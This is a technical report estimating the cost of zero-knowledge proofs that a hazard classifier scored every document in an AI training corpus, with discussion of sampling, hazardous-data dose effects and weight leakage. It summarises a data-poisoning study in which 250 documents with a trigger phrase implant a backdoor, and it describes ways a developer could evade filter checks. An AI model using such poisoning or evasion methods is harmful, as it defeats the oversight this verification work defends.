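Researchers who study how to verify claims about AI training have generally ruled out cryptographic proofs as too slow. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes a way for governments to enforce rules on large training runs, including rules about what the training text contains. He sets cryptographic methods aside because they are very inefficient and nobody can yet apply them to the largest runs. Instead, chips would save occasional snapshots of the model's weights, and inspectors would later check that the declared training would have produced them.

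*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent ways for rival states to check each other's AI development: security features in chips, two kinds of external monitoring device, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Zero-knowledge proofs are not among them.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) makes the same objection to proofs of inference, saying that the best systems are still thousands of times slower than running the model and so are infeasible for large models. It cites zkLLM, a 2024 prover by Sun and colleagues, and the claim is fair for that prover. zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. An A100 GPU at its peak speed could run the same computation in about 0.17 seconds, nearly 5,000 times faster. But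 newer provers are much faster, and running a filter takes far less computation than training.

### Why training is harder to prove than filtering

To prove training, the developer must prove each update of the model's weights, including the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, backpropagation, and the change to the weights. *zkLLMPoT* cites a prover called Kaizen that takes about 15 minutes per update for VGG-11, an older image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 updates one after another would take nearly three years. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* gives proving times of two to four minutes per step for fine-tuning models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

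A hazard filter needs only forward passes through a small network with fixed weights. O'Brien and colleagues count about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations for running their classifier and 3.14 × 10²² for training the model, so the classifier used about 0.25% as much computing as the training. If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computing as the work it proves, proving the filter would take about 2.5 times as much computing as the training did, compared with 1,000 times as much for proving the training itself.

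That would still be too expensive for most developers. Whether they can afford a filter proof depends on how far the overhead can fall below 1,000.

### The speed of current provers

The table gives the speeds that developers report for their own provers. Each is for a single GPU, except DeepProve's, which is for a CPU server.

| Prover | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Zero knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
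| zkLLM | OPT-350M | A100 | 18 | Yes |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | A100 | 2.6 | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | A100 | 9 to 12 | Yes, but timed on the main operations only |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion parameters | A100 | 3.9 | Yes, but timed on the main operations only |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | CPU server | 1.4 | Yes |
| Sable, batch of four | Qwen2.5-32B | RTX PRO 6000 | 65 | No |
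| FlashProve, batch of 24 | Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 110 | Yes |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | H100 | 53 | Claimed by the vendor |

Independent timings are rare and can be less favourable. The speed that Gailly and colleagues report for DeepProve implies that proving a run of Gemma 3 on 1,024 tokens takes about 12 minutes. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that it took 21 minutes on its team's own equipment.

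FlashProve is the fastest prover in the table, and it also provides zero knowledge. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes it as a prototype by Anthropic with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token. Its reported speed depends on batching. Solberg reports that a batch of 24 prompts with 1,024 tokens each takes 223 seconds, or about 9 seconds per prompt. A single prompt takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper about a different way of checking a model's output.

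By default, a FlashProve proof covers one pass over the prompt and the single token that the model predicts next. Scoring a document also takes one pass and produces one output, but a developer would have to modify FlashProve to use it for this. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models and texts of up to 1,024 tokens, whereas ModernBERT-Large is a dense network that reads up to 8,192 tokens.

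Infobae also relays Anthropic's comparison with VerInf, an earlier system that took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens through the same model. FlashProve would take about 9 seconds at its batched speed, which is more than 5,000 times faster. The comparison comes from FlashProve's developer and the hardware may differ, but it shows how quickly estimates of proving time can go out of date.

Attestable's figures are harder to assess because the company hasn't published its code. It reports speeds of 53 to 77 tokens per second. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the company calls these alpha results, limits texts to about 16,000 tokens, and rounds the numbers in matrix products to integers. For a model of 31 billion parameters, the reported speed works out at 0.4 to 0.6 trillionths of a second per parameter and token. This is plausible because Sable and FlashProve, whose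 code is public, have speeds in the same range.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proves only a random sample of the steps in each model run to save work. Proving one response from Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with the same width and number of layers as ModernBERT-Large, took 450 seconds of GPU time. At that rate, a billion documents would take 125 million hours of GPU time. The default settings also accept a run in which almost half of the computation is wrong. Those settings may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but one wrong step near the end of a classifier could change a document's score. Lowering the accepted share of wrong computation to 10% would require 6.6 times as many samples, and the proving time would rise roughly in proportion.

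### From large language models to a hazard classifier

Any total for a trillion tokens is again an extrapolation from provers tested on other models. The simplest method assumes proving time is proportional to the number of parameters. In a batch of four, Sable takes 0.48 trillionths of a second per parameter per token. ModernBERT-Large has about 395 million parameters, so proving a trillion tokens would take roughly 190 million GPU-seconds, or 52,000 GPU-hours. The same calculation gives about 61,000 GPU-hours for FlashProve.

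These totals are probably too low, because proving time falls more slowly than the number of parameters. When Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM with 2,048 tokens, LLaMA-2-13B took only 7.2 times as long to prove as OPT-350M, although it has 37 times as many parameters. In *zkLLMPoT*, models with about a tenth as many parameters as the largest one tested took a third to a half as long to prove.

A network's width multiplied by its number of layers is a better guide to proving time, because activations and lookups grow only in proportion to width. This product is 8.3 times as large for LLaMA-2-13B (5,120 × 40) as for OPT-350M (1,024 × 24), which is close to the measured ratio of proving times, 7.2.

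Solberg's lookup counts fit the same pattern. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses a tenth as many parameters per token as Qwen3-32B but needs 33% as many lookups. That is close to the ratio of the two models' width times number of layers, which is 30%.

ModernBERT-Large has a width of 1,024 and 28 layers. The table gives the GPU-hours each prover would need for a trillion tokens on the model it was tested on, followed by that total scaled down to the classifier by each method.

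| Prover and tested model | Tested model | Classifier, scaled by parameters | Classifier, scaled by width × layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4.3 million | 52,000 | 375,000 |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 2.5 million | 61,000 | 295,000 |
| zkLLM, LLaMA-2-13B | 109 million | 3.3 million | 15 million |
| zkLLM, OPT-350M | 15 million | 17 million | 18 million |

The two zkLLM rows are estimates of the same quantity with the same prover, so a sound scaling method should make them agree. They differ by a factor of five when scaled by parameters, but are within about 20% of each other when scaled by width and layers.

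With a fast prover, about 300,000 to 375,000 GPU-hours is therefore a more realistic estimate than 52,000. A thousand GPUs could finish the work in about two weeks. Solberg quotes a public rental price of $2.50 per hour for the GPU used to test Sable. At that price, 375,000 hours would cost about $940,000, or roughly a tenth of a cent per document. H100s may cost more per hour. Proofs for a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the size of FineWeb at its release, would cost about $14 million.

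The estimates for the classifier range from 52,000 to 18 million GPU-hours, a more than 300-fold difference. Most of the difference comes from the choice of prover. Per parameter and token, zkLLM took about 63 times as long on its largest model as Sable took on Qwen2.5-32B in a batch of four. Solberg notes that newer hardware explains part of Sable's advantage, because its GPU has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100. The remaining factor of about five comes from assuming that proving time shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters.

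### What could change the estimate

Multiplying width by layers is only a rough rule. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network that is wider than the layer itself. This network is 5.4 times as wide in Qwen2.5-32B but only about 2.6 times as wide in ModernBERT-Large, so the classifier would have fewer activations than the rule predicts. But ModernBERT-Large also compares each token with later ones, which the language models don't do. This extra work should be modest for typical web documents, because two-thirds of the classifier's attention layers compare only nearby tokens.

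Small networks can also leave a GPU idle. In Sable's proofs of single sequences, each layer requires about 3,800 short steps that take 12 to 18 microseconds each, however little data they process. A narrower network has less data to process at each step, so the developer would need to put more text in each batch to keep the GPU busy. This should be possible because a narrower layer uses less memory per token.

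The estimate leaves out some necessary work. Joining the proofs would add perhaps a tenth to the total, and padding short documents would add more. Sable would also need a zero-knowledge layer, but this needn't take much more computing, since FlashProve's total already includes zero knowledge and is lower than Sable's. FlashProve must renew its commitment to the model's weights after about 16 million requests, or about 60 times for a billion documents. Even if each renewal took 39 minutes, as it does for Llama 4 Maverick, this would add only about 40 hours.

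The most useful missing measurement is the speed of a fast prover run in bulk on an encoder, the type of network that reads a whole text and produces a score or label. Someone would first have to adapt a prover to that architecture. Solberg expects supporting other architectures would mean rearranging the components of Sable's proof without changing the underlying protocol. At the estimated speed, a test that proved a hundred documents of a thousand tokens each would take one GPU a little over two minutes.

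Until someone does this, the safest upper limit for Sable is the 4.3 million GPU-hours, or about $11 million, it would need to prove that Qwen2.5-32B was run on a trillion tokens. A classifier with a fraction of the width and fewer than half the layers should take less.

### Why the overhead is higher for a small classifier

Prover overhead depends on how fast the model runs without a proof. Solberg's figure of 41 to 50 comes from comparing Sable with a serving program written for the same integer version of the model. That comparison includes generating 16 tokens one at a time, which is slow for any language model and which a classifier doesn't need to do. Solberg's program reads a 4,096-token prompt in 1.30 seconds, and the proof takes 92.5 seconds, so the overhead for reading alone is a factor of about 71.

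The overhead is larger when measured against a faster serving program. SGLang, which is widely used, processes the same prompt in 0.46 seconds using 8-bit numbers, so the proof takes about 200 times as long. Help Net Security reports FlashProve's overhead as 72 to 94 times per GPU compared with vLLM, another optimised program.

For a small classifier the overhead is probably higher still. Running ModernBERT-Large on a trillion tokens takes about 7.9 × 10²⁰ operations, counting two per parameter per token. An H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, about 40% of its peak, would finish in roughly 550 hours. The estimated proving time of 295,000 to 375,000 GPU-hours is between 540 and 680 times as long. With a smaller model, the time for the plain run falls roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but the proving time falls much less.

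Developers don't always run their classifiers that efficiently. O'Brien and colleagues used about 2,900 GPU-hours on 80 H100s to run their filter, including the keyword search. They counted 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which corresponds to about 97 billion tokens of classifier input at two operations per parameter per token. Proving the scores for that much text would take 29,000 to 37,000 GPU-hours, or 15 to 19 days on the same 80 GPUs, only 10 to 13 times as long as the filter took.

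### The proof as a share of training

Developers are likely to compare the price of a proof with the price of training the model. Training takes about six operations per parameter and token, three times as many as running a model of the same size. Let c be the number of parameters in the classifier, m the number in the trained model, q the fraction of the text that the classifier reads, and h the prover overhead. If the model trains on each token once, the proof takes

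h × q × c / (3m)

times as much computing as the training.

O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used 0.25% of the training computation, and this measured share can replace q × c / (3m). The proof would then take about 12% of the training computation at an overhead of 50 and 74% at an overhead of 300. At an overhead of 600, near the middle of the estimated range for a small classifier, it would take almost one and a half times the training computation.

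Even the 0.25% depends on the keyword list. The 97 billion tokens are only about 18% of the full 550 billion, so the operation count presumably covers just the documents that the list sent to the classifier. Those documents would average about 2,300 tokens, roughly twice the average for all the text, which makes sense because longer documents have more chances to contain two of the listed terms. The list therefore saves less proving than the document counts suggest, because it exempts 91% of the documents from the classifier but only about 82% of the tokens.

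The next table uses the formula to show the proof's computation as a percentage of training computation for several sizes of trained model, with and without the same keyword list. The classifier has 395 million parameters.

| Parameters used per token in training | All text, overhead 50 | All text, overhead 600 | After keyword list, overhead 50 | After keyword list, overhead 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
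| 7 billion | 94% | 1,130% | 17% | 200% |
| 17 billion | 39% | 465% | 7% | 82% |
| 70 billion | 9% | 113% | 1.7% | 20% |
| 400 billion | 1.6% | 20% | 0.3% | 3.5% |

For the smallest model, these percentages are somewhat higher than those based on O'Brien and colleagues' own counts, because their counts include more than six training operations per parameter per token.

The proof takes less computing relative to training when the model is larger, because the same classifier can filter text for a model of any size. A developer that trains a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens and proves every score might use 11 times as much computing for the proof as for training. With a 400-billion-parameter model and a keyword list, the proof might add only 3.5% to the computing used for training, which a company under pressure to show that its filter worked could reasonably accept.

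For a mixture of experts, only the parameters that each token uses count towards the training computation. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion for each token, so it belongs in the 17-billion row. The proof would therefore take much more computation relative to training than it would for a dense model with 400 billion parameters.

A filtered corpus needs to be proved only once, so proving takes a smaller share of the training compute if the developer trains several models on the corpus or makes more passes over it. If the developer instead adds more text and trains on it once, the compute for proving and training grows in proportion, and the share stays the same.

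### Reducing the total

A keyword list that cuts the classifier's input to 18% of the tokens reduces the computing needed per trillion tokens from 295,000–375,000 GPU-hours to 52,000–67,000, which costs $130,000 to $167,000 at Solberg's rental price. The developer also has to prove that the keyword search was run on all the text, and these totals don't include that work. Proving only the clean-corpus statement would reduce the classifier work further.

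Developers could also design the classifier to reduce proving time. Halving a network's width while keeping the same number of layers leaves roughly a quarter of the parameters and about halves the proving time. Removing half the layers instead would also halve the proving time but leave half the parameters. For the same proving time, a wide network with few layers can therefore have more parameters than a narrow one with many. Nobody appears to have tested classifiers designed this way, so it is unclear whether the wide network would also recognise hazardous text better.

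Sampling saves far more computing than any of these changes. At the speed estimated for Sable, proving the scores of 4,603 documents with a thousand tokens each would take less than two GPU-hours and cost under $5. A sample of 4.6 million documents would take about 1,700 GPU-hours and cost about $4,300, and it would have a 99% chance of catching at least one violation if one document in a million were in violation. Proving every document's score would cost more than 200 times as much as proving the larger sample.

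## How many unscored documents would matter

A sample of 4.6 million documents could miss about a thousand unscored documents in a billion, while a full proof would rule them out. The full proof is worth doing only if a thousand documents could make a model noticeably more dangerous.

There is a good argument that a thousand unscored documents may hardly matter compared with the hazardous text that every classifier mistakenly gives low scores. That text stays in the corpus even if the developer proves every score. The counterargument is that a developer can choose the most useful documents to skip, whereas a classifier misses documents by accident.

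### What classifiers miss

The classifier that Chen and colleagues ran over Anthropic's whole corpus had an F1 score of 0.94. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, with recall R, the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If precision and recall are equal, a score of 0.94 means that the classifier misses 6% of hazardous documents. If everything it flags is hazardous, it misses 11%. The classifier could also miss none and flag harmless text more often.

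The miss rate on real text may be higher. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering questions from a test of hazardous knowledge and from ordinary science exams. The large prompted classifier did best on these documents. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered text. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

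In one version of their pipeline, O'Brien and colleagues raised the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, and it removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents, about 5.7 million in all. If that is roughly how many hazardous documents the keyword list caught, and the list missed another 2%, about 115,000 stayed in the corpus, not counting the classifier's own mistakes. At the same rate, a billion-document corpus would have about 230,000. Leaving a thousand more hazardous documents unscored would raise that number by less than half a percent.

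### What changes when a filter removes less

O'Brien and colleagues also trained models with every combination of their two filters. The table gives the models' percentage scores on questions about hazardous biology. In the completion test, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing gives 25% on both tests.

| Pretraining filter | Annealing filter | Multiple choice | Completion | Average |
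|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 29.9 |
| Keywords | Keywords, then classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 30.4 |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 30.5 |
| Keywords, then classifier | Keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 31.0 |

Filtering lowers the average score by 9 or 10 points, and the choice of filter changes it by about one point. The multiple-choice test has 868 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to rank the filters. Yet the filters remove very different amounts of text. In the annealing stage, the keyword list alone removes 3.9 million more documents than the list and classifier together.

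This supports the first argument only weakly. The classifier had scored those 3.9 million documents below the threshold, so most were probably harmless. The comparison shows that removing more harmless text gives little extra protection, but it doesn't measure the effect of leaving hazardous text in.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they treated biology as the unwanted topic in English Wikipedia. A 254-million-parameter model trained without the biology articles predicted biology text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% of the computation. Also removing the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which contain some biology, lowered this only to 4%.

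### Documents chosen on purpose

The documents a classifier misses probably teach a model less about the hazard, on average, than the ones it catches. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that unwanted text often appears inside otherwise benign documents. A classifier can easily miss a few sentences in a long article, but a complete laboratory protocol should score high. A developer who wanted the model to keep a hazardous capability would keep those protocols in the corpus.

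How many unscored documents would matter depends on how unevenly the hazardous value is spread across the corpus. The clearest evidence comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained several protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text, after removing sets of virus proteins of different sizes. For a model with 650 million parameters, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the training entries) raised its prediction error on virus proteins by 0.102 nats, the paper's unit of error. Removing all virus proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the entries) raised it by 0.161 nats.

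The smaller set therefore accounted for about 63% of the effect with 1/42 of the entries. The damage stayed mostly within the virus families the researchers had removed. In their largest model, trained without any virus proteins, retroviruses alone accounted for about 78% of the total loss among the families with enough test sequences. If hazardous text is as uneven, a developer could skip very few documents and keep most of what the filter was meant to remove. But Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and didn't test a model that kept only the most valuable entries.

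A full proof wouldn't necessarily stop such a developer, who has the classifier and can reword hazardous documents until they score below the threshold. An honest proof of every score would then pass. Rewording may lose some technical detail, but nobody appears to have measured how much. The developer might also find it simpler to train the model on the hazardous documents later, outside the committed corpus. The full proof therefore adds protection mainly against a developer who would leave documents unscored but wouldn't disguise them.

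### How much text restores a capability

To test how easily someone could undo their filter, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 scientific papers close to the target topic, for a total of 305 million tokens over two passes. They report that the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps. Maiwald and colleagues describe the same experiment as recovering the lost performance within that number of steps, and put the computing cost below $100. On either reading, the filter's protection starts to fail at about tens of thousands of specialist papers.

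Maiwald and colleagues restored protein models' lost performance at every model size with at most 1.4 billion tokens of the removed sequences, compared with about 315 billion tokens of pretraining. The most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79.

These amounts don't translate directly into documents left in a corpus. Fine-tuning concentrates the hazardous text at the end of training, while skipped documents would be scattered among a billion others. Recovery speed is also an imperfect measure of what a model hasn't learned. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a change to a model's attention weights that slows fine-tuning without altering the model's outputs or removing any more data.

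Shilov and colleagues came closer to the right experiment, but with very small models of up to 64 million parameters. They trained the models on children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish as a stand-in for the hazardous topic, and varied how much Spanish the filter missed. The models' ability to predict Spanish improved quickly when even a little got through. At the smallest failure rate they reported, the filter missed 1% of the Spanish text, which is about 7 million tokens in a corpus of 1.2 billion and thousands of times denser than one document in a million.

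If hazardous documents were interchangeable, a curve that rises steeply and then flattens would favour sampling. The documents that the classifier missed would already have brought the model to the flat part, so a thousand more would add little. But hazardous documents may not be interchangeable. Any Spanish story helps a model learn Spanish, whereas a paper about growing a virus may not help with the next step in making a weapon.

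### Why 250 documents can implant a backdoor

The smallest number in this literature comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would output gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in its input and behave normally otherwise.

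Researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and found that the success of a poisoning attack depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the corpus. One hundred poisoned documents had no clear effect, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

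Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models will need more accurate filters. But the figure of 250 is for a backdoor and doesn't apply to hazardous knowledge. The model learns the same simple association from all 250 documents, with a phrase that has no other use in the corpus. Knowing how to make a weapon involves many separate facts, which a model might need far more documents to learn. It might also need fewer, if a single document held the one detail that was missing everywhere else.

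Other kinds of harm may depend on the share of hazardous documents rather than their number. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained image generators with different amounts of unsafe pictures, such as those showing violence or nudity. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to unsafe output 20.6% of the time in a training set of 8 million images and 26.2% in a set of 1 million. When they kept the share at 1.2%, the two sizes gave about the same result. If hazardous text worked this way, one document in a million would have almost no effect.

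If the dangerous amount is a fixed share of the corpus, an auditor can use the same sample size for any corpus, but if it is a fixed number of documents, the sample has to grow with the corpus because the same few documents become harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that knowledge depends on a small set of documents, unlike general tendencies such as toxicity, but neither the backdoor experiment nor the unsafe-image experiment tested knowledge.

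### Sample sizes for different danger levels

Suppose that 250 documents in a billion really were enough to matter. The sample size for 99% detection would then be

m = 10⁹ × (1 − 0.01^(1/250)) ≈ 18.3 million,

which is under 2% of the corpus. The table compares this with other assumptions, using the estimate for Sable of 375,000 GPU-hours per billion documents at $2.50 per hour.

| Documents that would matter | Sample for 99% detection | GPU-hours | Cost |
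|---|---|---|---|
| 24,453 (the fine-tuning papers) | 188,000 | 71 | $180 |
| 250 (the backdoor result) | 18.3 million | 6,800 | $17,000 |
| 10 | 369 million | 138,000 | $346,000 |
| 1 | 990 million | 371,000 | $928,000 |

Sampling takes less than half as much work as a full proof unless six or fewer unscored documents would matter. An auditor who worries about 250 unscored documents therefore doesn't need a full proof, but does need a sample much larger than 4,603 documents, which would have only about a 0.1% chance of including one of the 250.

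If a verifier counts documents, a developer could get around the check by joining many papers into a few long files. The verifier can prevent this by sampling tokens instead. The 24,453 papers contain about 150 million tokens, so a random sample of about 30,000 tokens from a trillion-token corpus would have a 99% chance of including at least one from these papers, however the developer had arranged them.

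### The experiment that would settle it

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unanswered question how much data, and of what quality, it takes to teach a model dangerous capabilities, and how the answer changes with scale. Answering it would take a dose-response curve. Researchers would train the same model repeatedly on the same corpus, leave in a different number of hazardous documents each time, and measure what the model had learned.

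To compare accidental omissions with deliberate ones, researchers would need two versions of each dose, one drawn at random from the documents that a real classifier missed and the other made up of the most useful ones, picked by experts. Both versions should start from a corpus that already contains the classifier's usual misses, since the auditor needs to know what the skipped documents add to those. Repeating some doses in a larger corpus, as Friedrich and colleagues did with images, would show whether the number of skipped documents or their share of the corpus matters.

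The test would also need some questions whose answers appear only in the documents left in, because a general exam with a standard error of 1.6 points can't detect the effect of ten documents.

A first version needn't be very expensive, because O'Brien and colleagues have released models saved just before the annealing stage. Other researchers could add the documents to the last 50 billion tokens and skip the rest of the training. The published total for a complete run is 15,632 GPU-hours, which implies about 1,400 for this stage. Testing five doses in two versions, with three runs of each combination and three runs without added documents, would take about 47,000 GPU-hours, or $190,000 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Text that comes this late in training may have more effect than earlier text, so the result would probably overstate the danger of skipped documents.

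A first step that needs even fewer resources is to test the model that O'Brien and colleagues trained using the threshold of 0.5. Its training data included all the documents that scored between 0.0105 and 0.5, but their comparison of filters doesn't include the model. It is public, so anyone could run the same tests on it to see whether those documents made a difference.

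## Reusing one secret classifier in millions of proofs

An auditor who wants a 99% chance of catching at least one of 250 unscored documents in a billion has to sample 18.3 million documents. Each document appears in only one proof, but the classifier appears in all of them, so if every proof reveals a little about the classifier's weights, an outsider can combine that information. Each false proof also has a tiny chance of passing, and the chance that at least one passes grows with the number a developer submits.

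### Public and secret classifiers

A public classifier is simpler. Anyone can recompute its commitment from the published weights and study how it scores documents. They can also check that every committed weight is a whole number between −127 and 127, as Solberg's soundness theorem for Sable assumes. With larger numbers, the arithmetic could wrap around the prime and make a false result look correct. A developer with secret weights would have to prove once that they are all in range, which takes one lookup per weight. For a classifier the size of ModernBERT-Large, that is about 400 million lookups, under 1% of the number in a single proof of Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg hasn't built this range proof.

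But outsiders could also test hazardous documents against a public classifier, reword them until they pass, and post them where a web crawler would find them. Keeping the classifier secret makes this much harder.

A secret classifier also needs a commitment that hides the weights. *zkLLMPoT* points out that rounded weights take few values, so an auditor who suspects what a row contains could recompute its commitment and confirm the guess. An auditor could plausibly guess rows of a hazard classifier, because developers often make one by fine-tuning a public model, and any row that fine-tuning and rounding left unchanged would match the public version. Including a secret random number in the commitment prevents this, as it does for the corpus commitment.

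### How repeated openings expose the weights

Sable and FlashProve encode the weights with a Reed–Solomon code before committing to them. The code treats a column of weights as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at more points than are needed to determine it. For a column of weights 3 and 5, the polynomial is 3 + 5x, and its values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 13, 18 and 23. The developer commits to these four values, and each proof opens a random selection of them.

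Suppose one proof opens the 13 at x = 2. Many lines pass through that point, so the weights are still unknown. If another proof opens the 18 at x = 3, anyone can work out that the slope is 5 and the constant is 3.

Sable's longest columns have 2²³ weights, or about 8.4 million, and the encoded version has twice as many values. Each proof opens 153 random groups of four values. After T proofs, an outsider would have collected an expected fraction of

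1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

of the encoded values. Half of them are enough to solve for every weight, which takes about 2²² × ln 2 / 153 ≈ 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends the current system only for models with public weights.

A developer who published 61 million leaf proofs would exceed this limit by a factor of more than 3,000. Shorter columns are exposed after fewer proofs. By the same formula, a column of about a million weights would be exposed after roughly 2,400, fewer than the 4,603 needed to audit a small sample one document at a time.

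Combining the leaf proofs into one zero-knowledge top proof would keep them private, whether they cover a sample or the whole corpus. But Sable's recursive layer is unfinished, so for now a verifier has to receive the leaf proofs.

### Commitments that run out

A hiding commitment adds random numbers to each column. Suppose the developer adds a random third coefficient, 4, to the two weights in the example, so the polynomial becomes 3 + 5x + 4x². One opened value reveals nothing about the weights, because any pair of weights would fit it for some value of the random coefficient. Two values give an equation that links the weights, and three reveal all the coefficients. Adding more random numbers allows more openings before the weights start to leak, but the number of safe openings is always limited.

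Song argues that this limit applies to every hash-based commitment of this type if published proofs keep opening the same encoded weights. Adding new randomness to each proof doesn't help, because the verifier still has to read the original encoded values.

Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes VEIL, a tool from Succinct that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems and increases proving time by about 3%. Its security argument is thirty pages long and hasn't been peer reviewed, although Dalal used Claude to check the main theorems in the proof assistant Lean. By Song's argument, a developer who used such a tool with Sable would still have to keep the encoded weights out of the published proofs.

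According to Solberg, each FlashProve commitment is limited to about 16 million requests because it is capped at 688,127 batches. With 24 texts of 1,024 tokens in each batch, that is about 17 billion tokens, so a trillion tokens would need 60 commitments. If each document takes one place in a batch, shorter documents would require more commitments, for example 101 at 600 tokens per document. A smaller classifier might allow larger batches, and with ten times as many texts per batch, six commitments would be enough for 1,024-token texts.

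The verifier also needs a copy of every commitment. Help Net Security gives the size of a commitment as 6.5 MB for Llama 4 Maverick, so 60 commitments would take up 390 MB, which is tiny compared with the proofs.

Fresh commitments could let a dishonest developer switch to a more lenient classifier for part of the corpus, so the developer has to prove that the old and new commitments contain the same weights. Once both commitments are public, the verifier can use the same random-point check as for two long lists. The developer proves that both sets of weights give the same value at that point, without revealing the value.

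With 395 million weights and random numbers drawn from Sable's range of about 2¹²⁴ values, two different sets of weights would pass the test with a probability below 2⁻¹¹⁹. The test opens each commitment once, so the developer must save one opening of the old commitment.

FlashProve's secrecy also depends on the prover's code, which has to generate the random numbers correctly. Help Net Security reports that the prover, unlike the protocol, has not been formally verified. Song adds that the formal work covers zero knowledge for a single request but not yet for batches. According to Infobae, Anthropic warns that the time it takes to make a proof could reveal something about the weights. A filter's developer can avoid this leak by making all the proofs in private and publishing them together. FlashProve doesn't try to hide the model's architecture, so outsiders would still learn the classifier's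 width and number of layers.

### A commitment without an opening budget

Song's system, FlashProve-Next, never publishes the encoded weights. Suppose the classifier has two rows of weights, (3, 5) and (2, 1), which the developer encodes as 3 + 5x and 2 + x. At x = 2, these equal 13 and 4.

To use many weights at once, the developer combines the rows with random coefficients. With coefficients of 10 and 1, the combined row is (32, 51). To check that this row came from the committed weights, the verifier picks a random position, here x = 2. The combined row gives 32 + 51 × 2 = 134 there, which matches the 10 × 13 + 1 × 4 = 134 from the original rows.

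In an ordinary hash-based proof, the verifier would see the 13 and the 4. In Song's system, the developer uses those numbers and their hashes as private inputs to another proof, which shows that the hidden numbers belong to the published commitment and that the sums agree. The verifier knows which position the developer opened, but not what was there. The developer also masks every weight-dependent value with new random numbers for each proof, so Song's bound on leakage has no term that grows with the number of openings.

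A false combination passes the check at one position with a probability of at most 0.55, so Song checks 123 positions to reduce the chance that it passes them all to about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. The developer also has to prove once that it encoded the weights correctly. For a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, producing this proof took 3,624 seconds of GPU time and checking it took about a minute, which is negligible for a trillion-token corpus.

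The main doubt is that the secrecy claim may not apply to the version a developer would want to use. Song's zero-knowledge theorem covers an earlier design, and the newer version, which produced the 450-second proofs, still lacks a complete zero-knowledge argument. Song would have to show that someone without the weights could generate data indistinguishable from a real proof. FlashProve-Next also proves only a sample of each model run, so a developer would have to adapt the commitment to a prover that covers every step of the classifier.

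Song mentions that the developer could also avoid the budget by using a commitment that can be re-randomised. The commitments in *zkLLMPoT* have the necessary structure because, like those used in folding, they can be added together, and so can their secret random numbers. The developer can then prove a fact about a combination of rows without sending the combination. However, provers with this type of commitment have so far been much slower than Sable or FlashProve.

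### What the results reveal

Even a zero-knowledge proof reveals its statement, which can help someone copy or evade the classifier. The statement reveals the most when it includes scores. A billion scores of 16 bits each take up 2 GB, five times as much as the weights of ModernBERT-Large at 8 bits each. If outsiders could match the scores to public web pages, they would have plenty of data to train a close copy.

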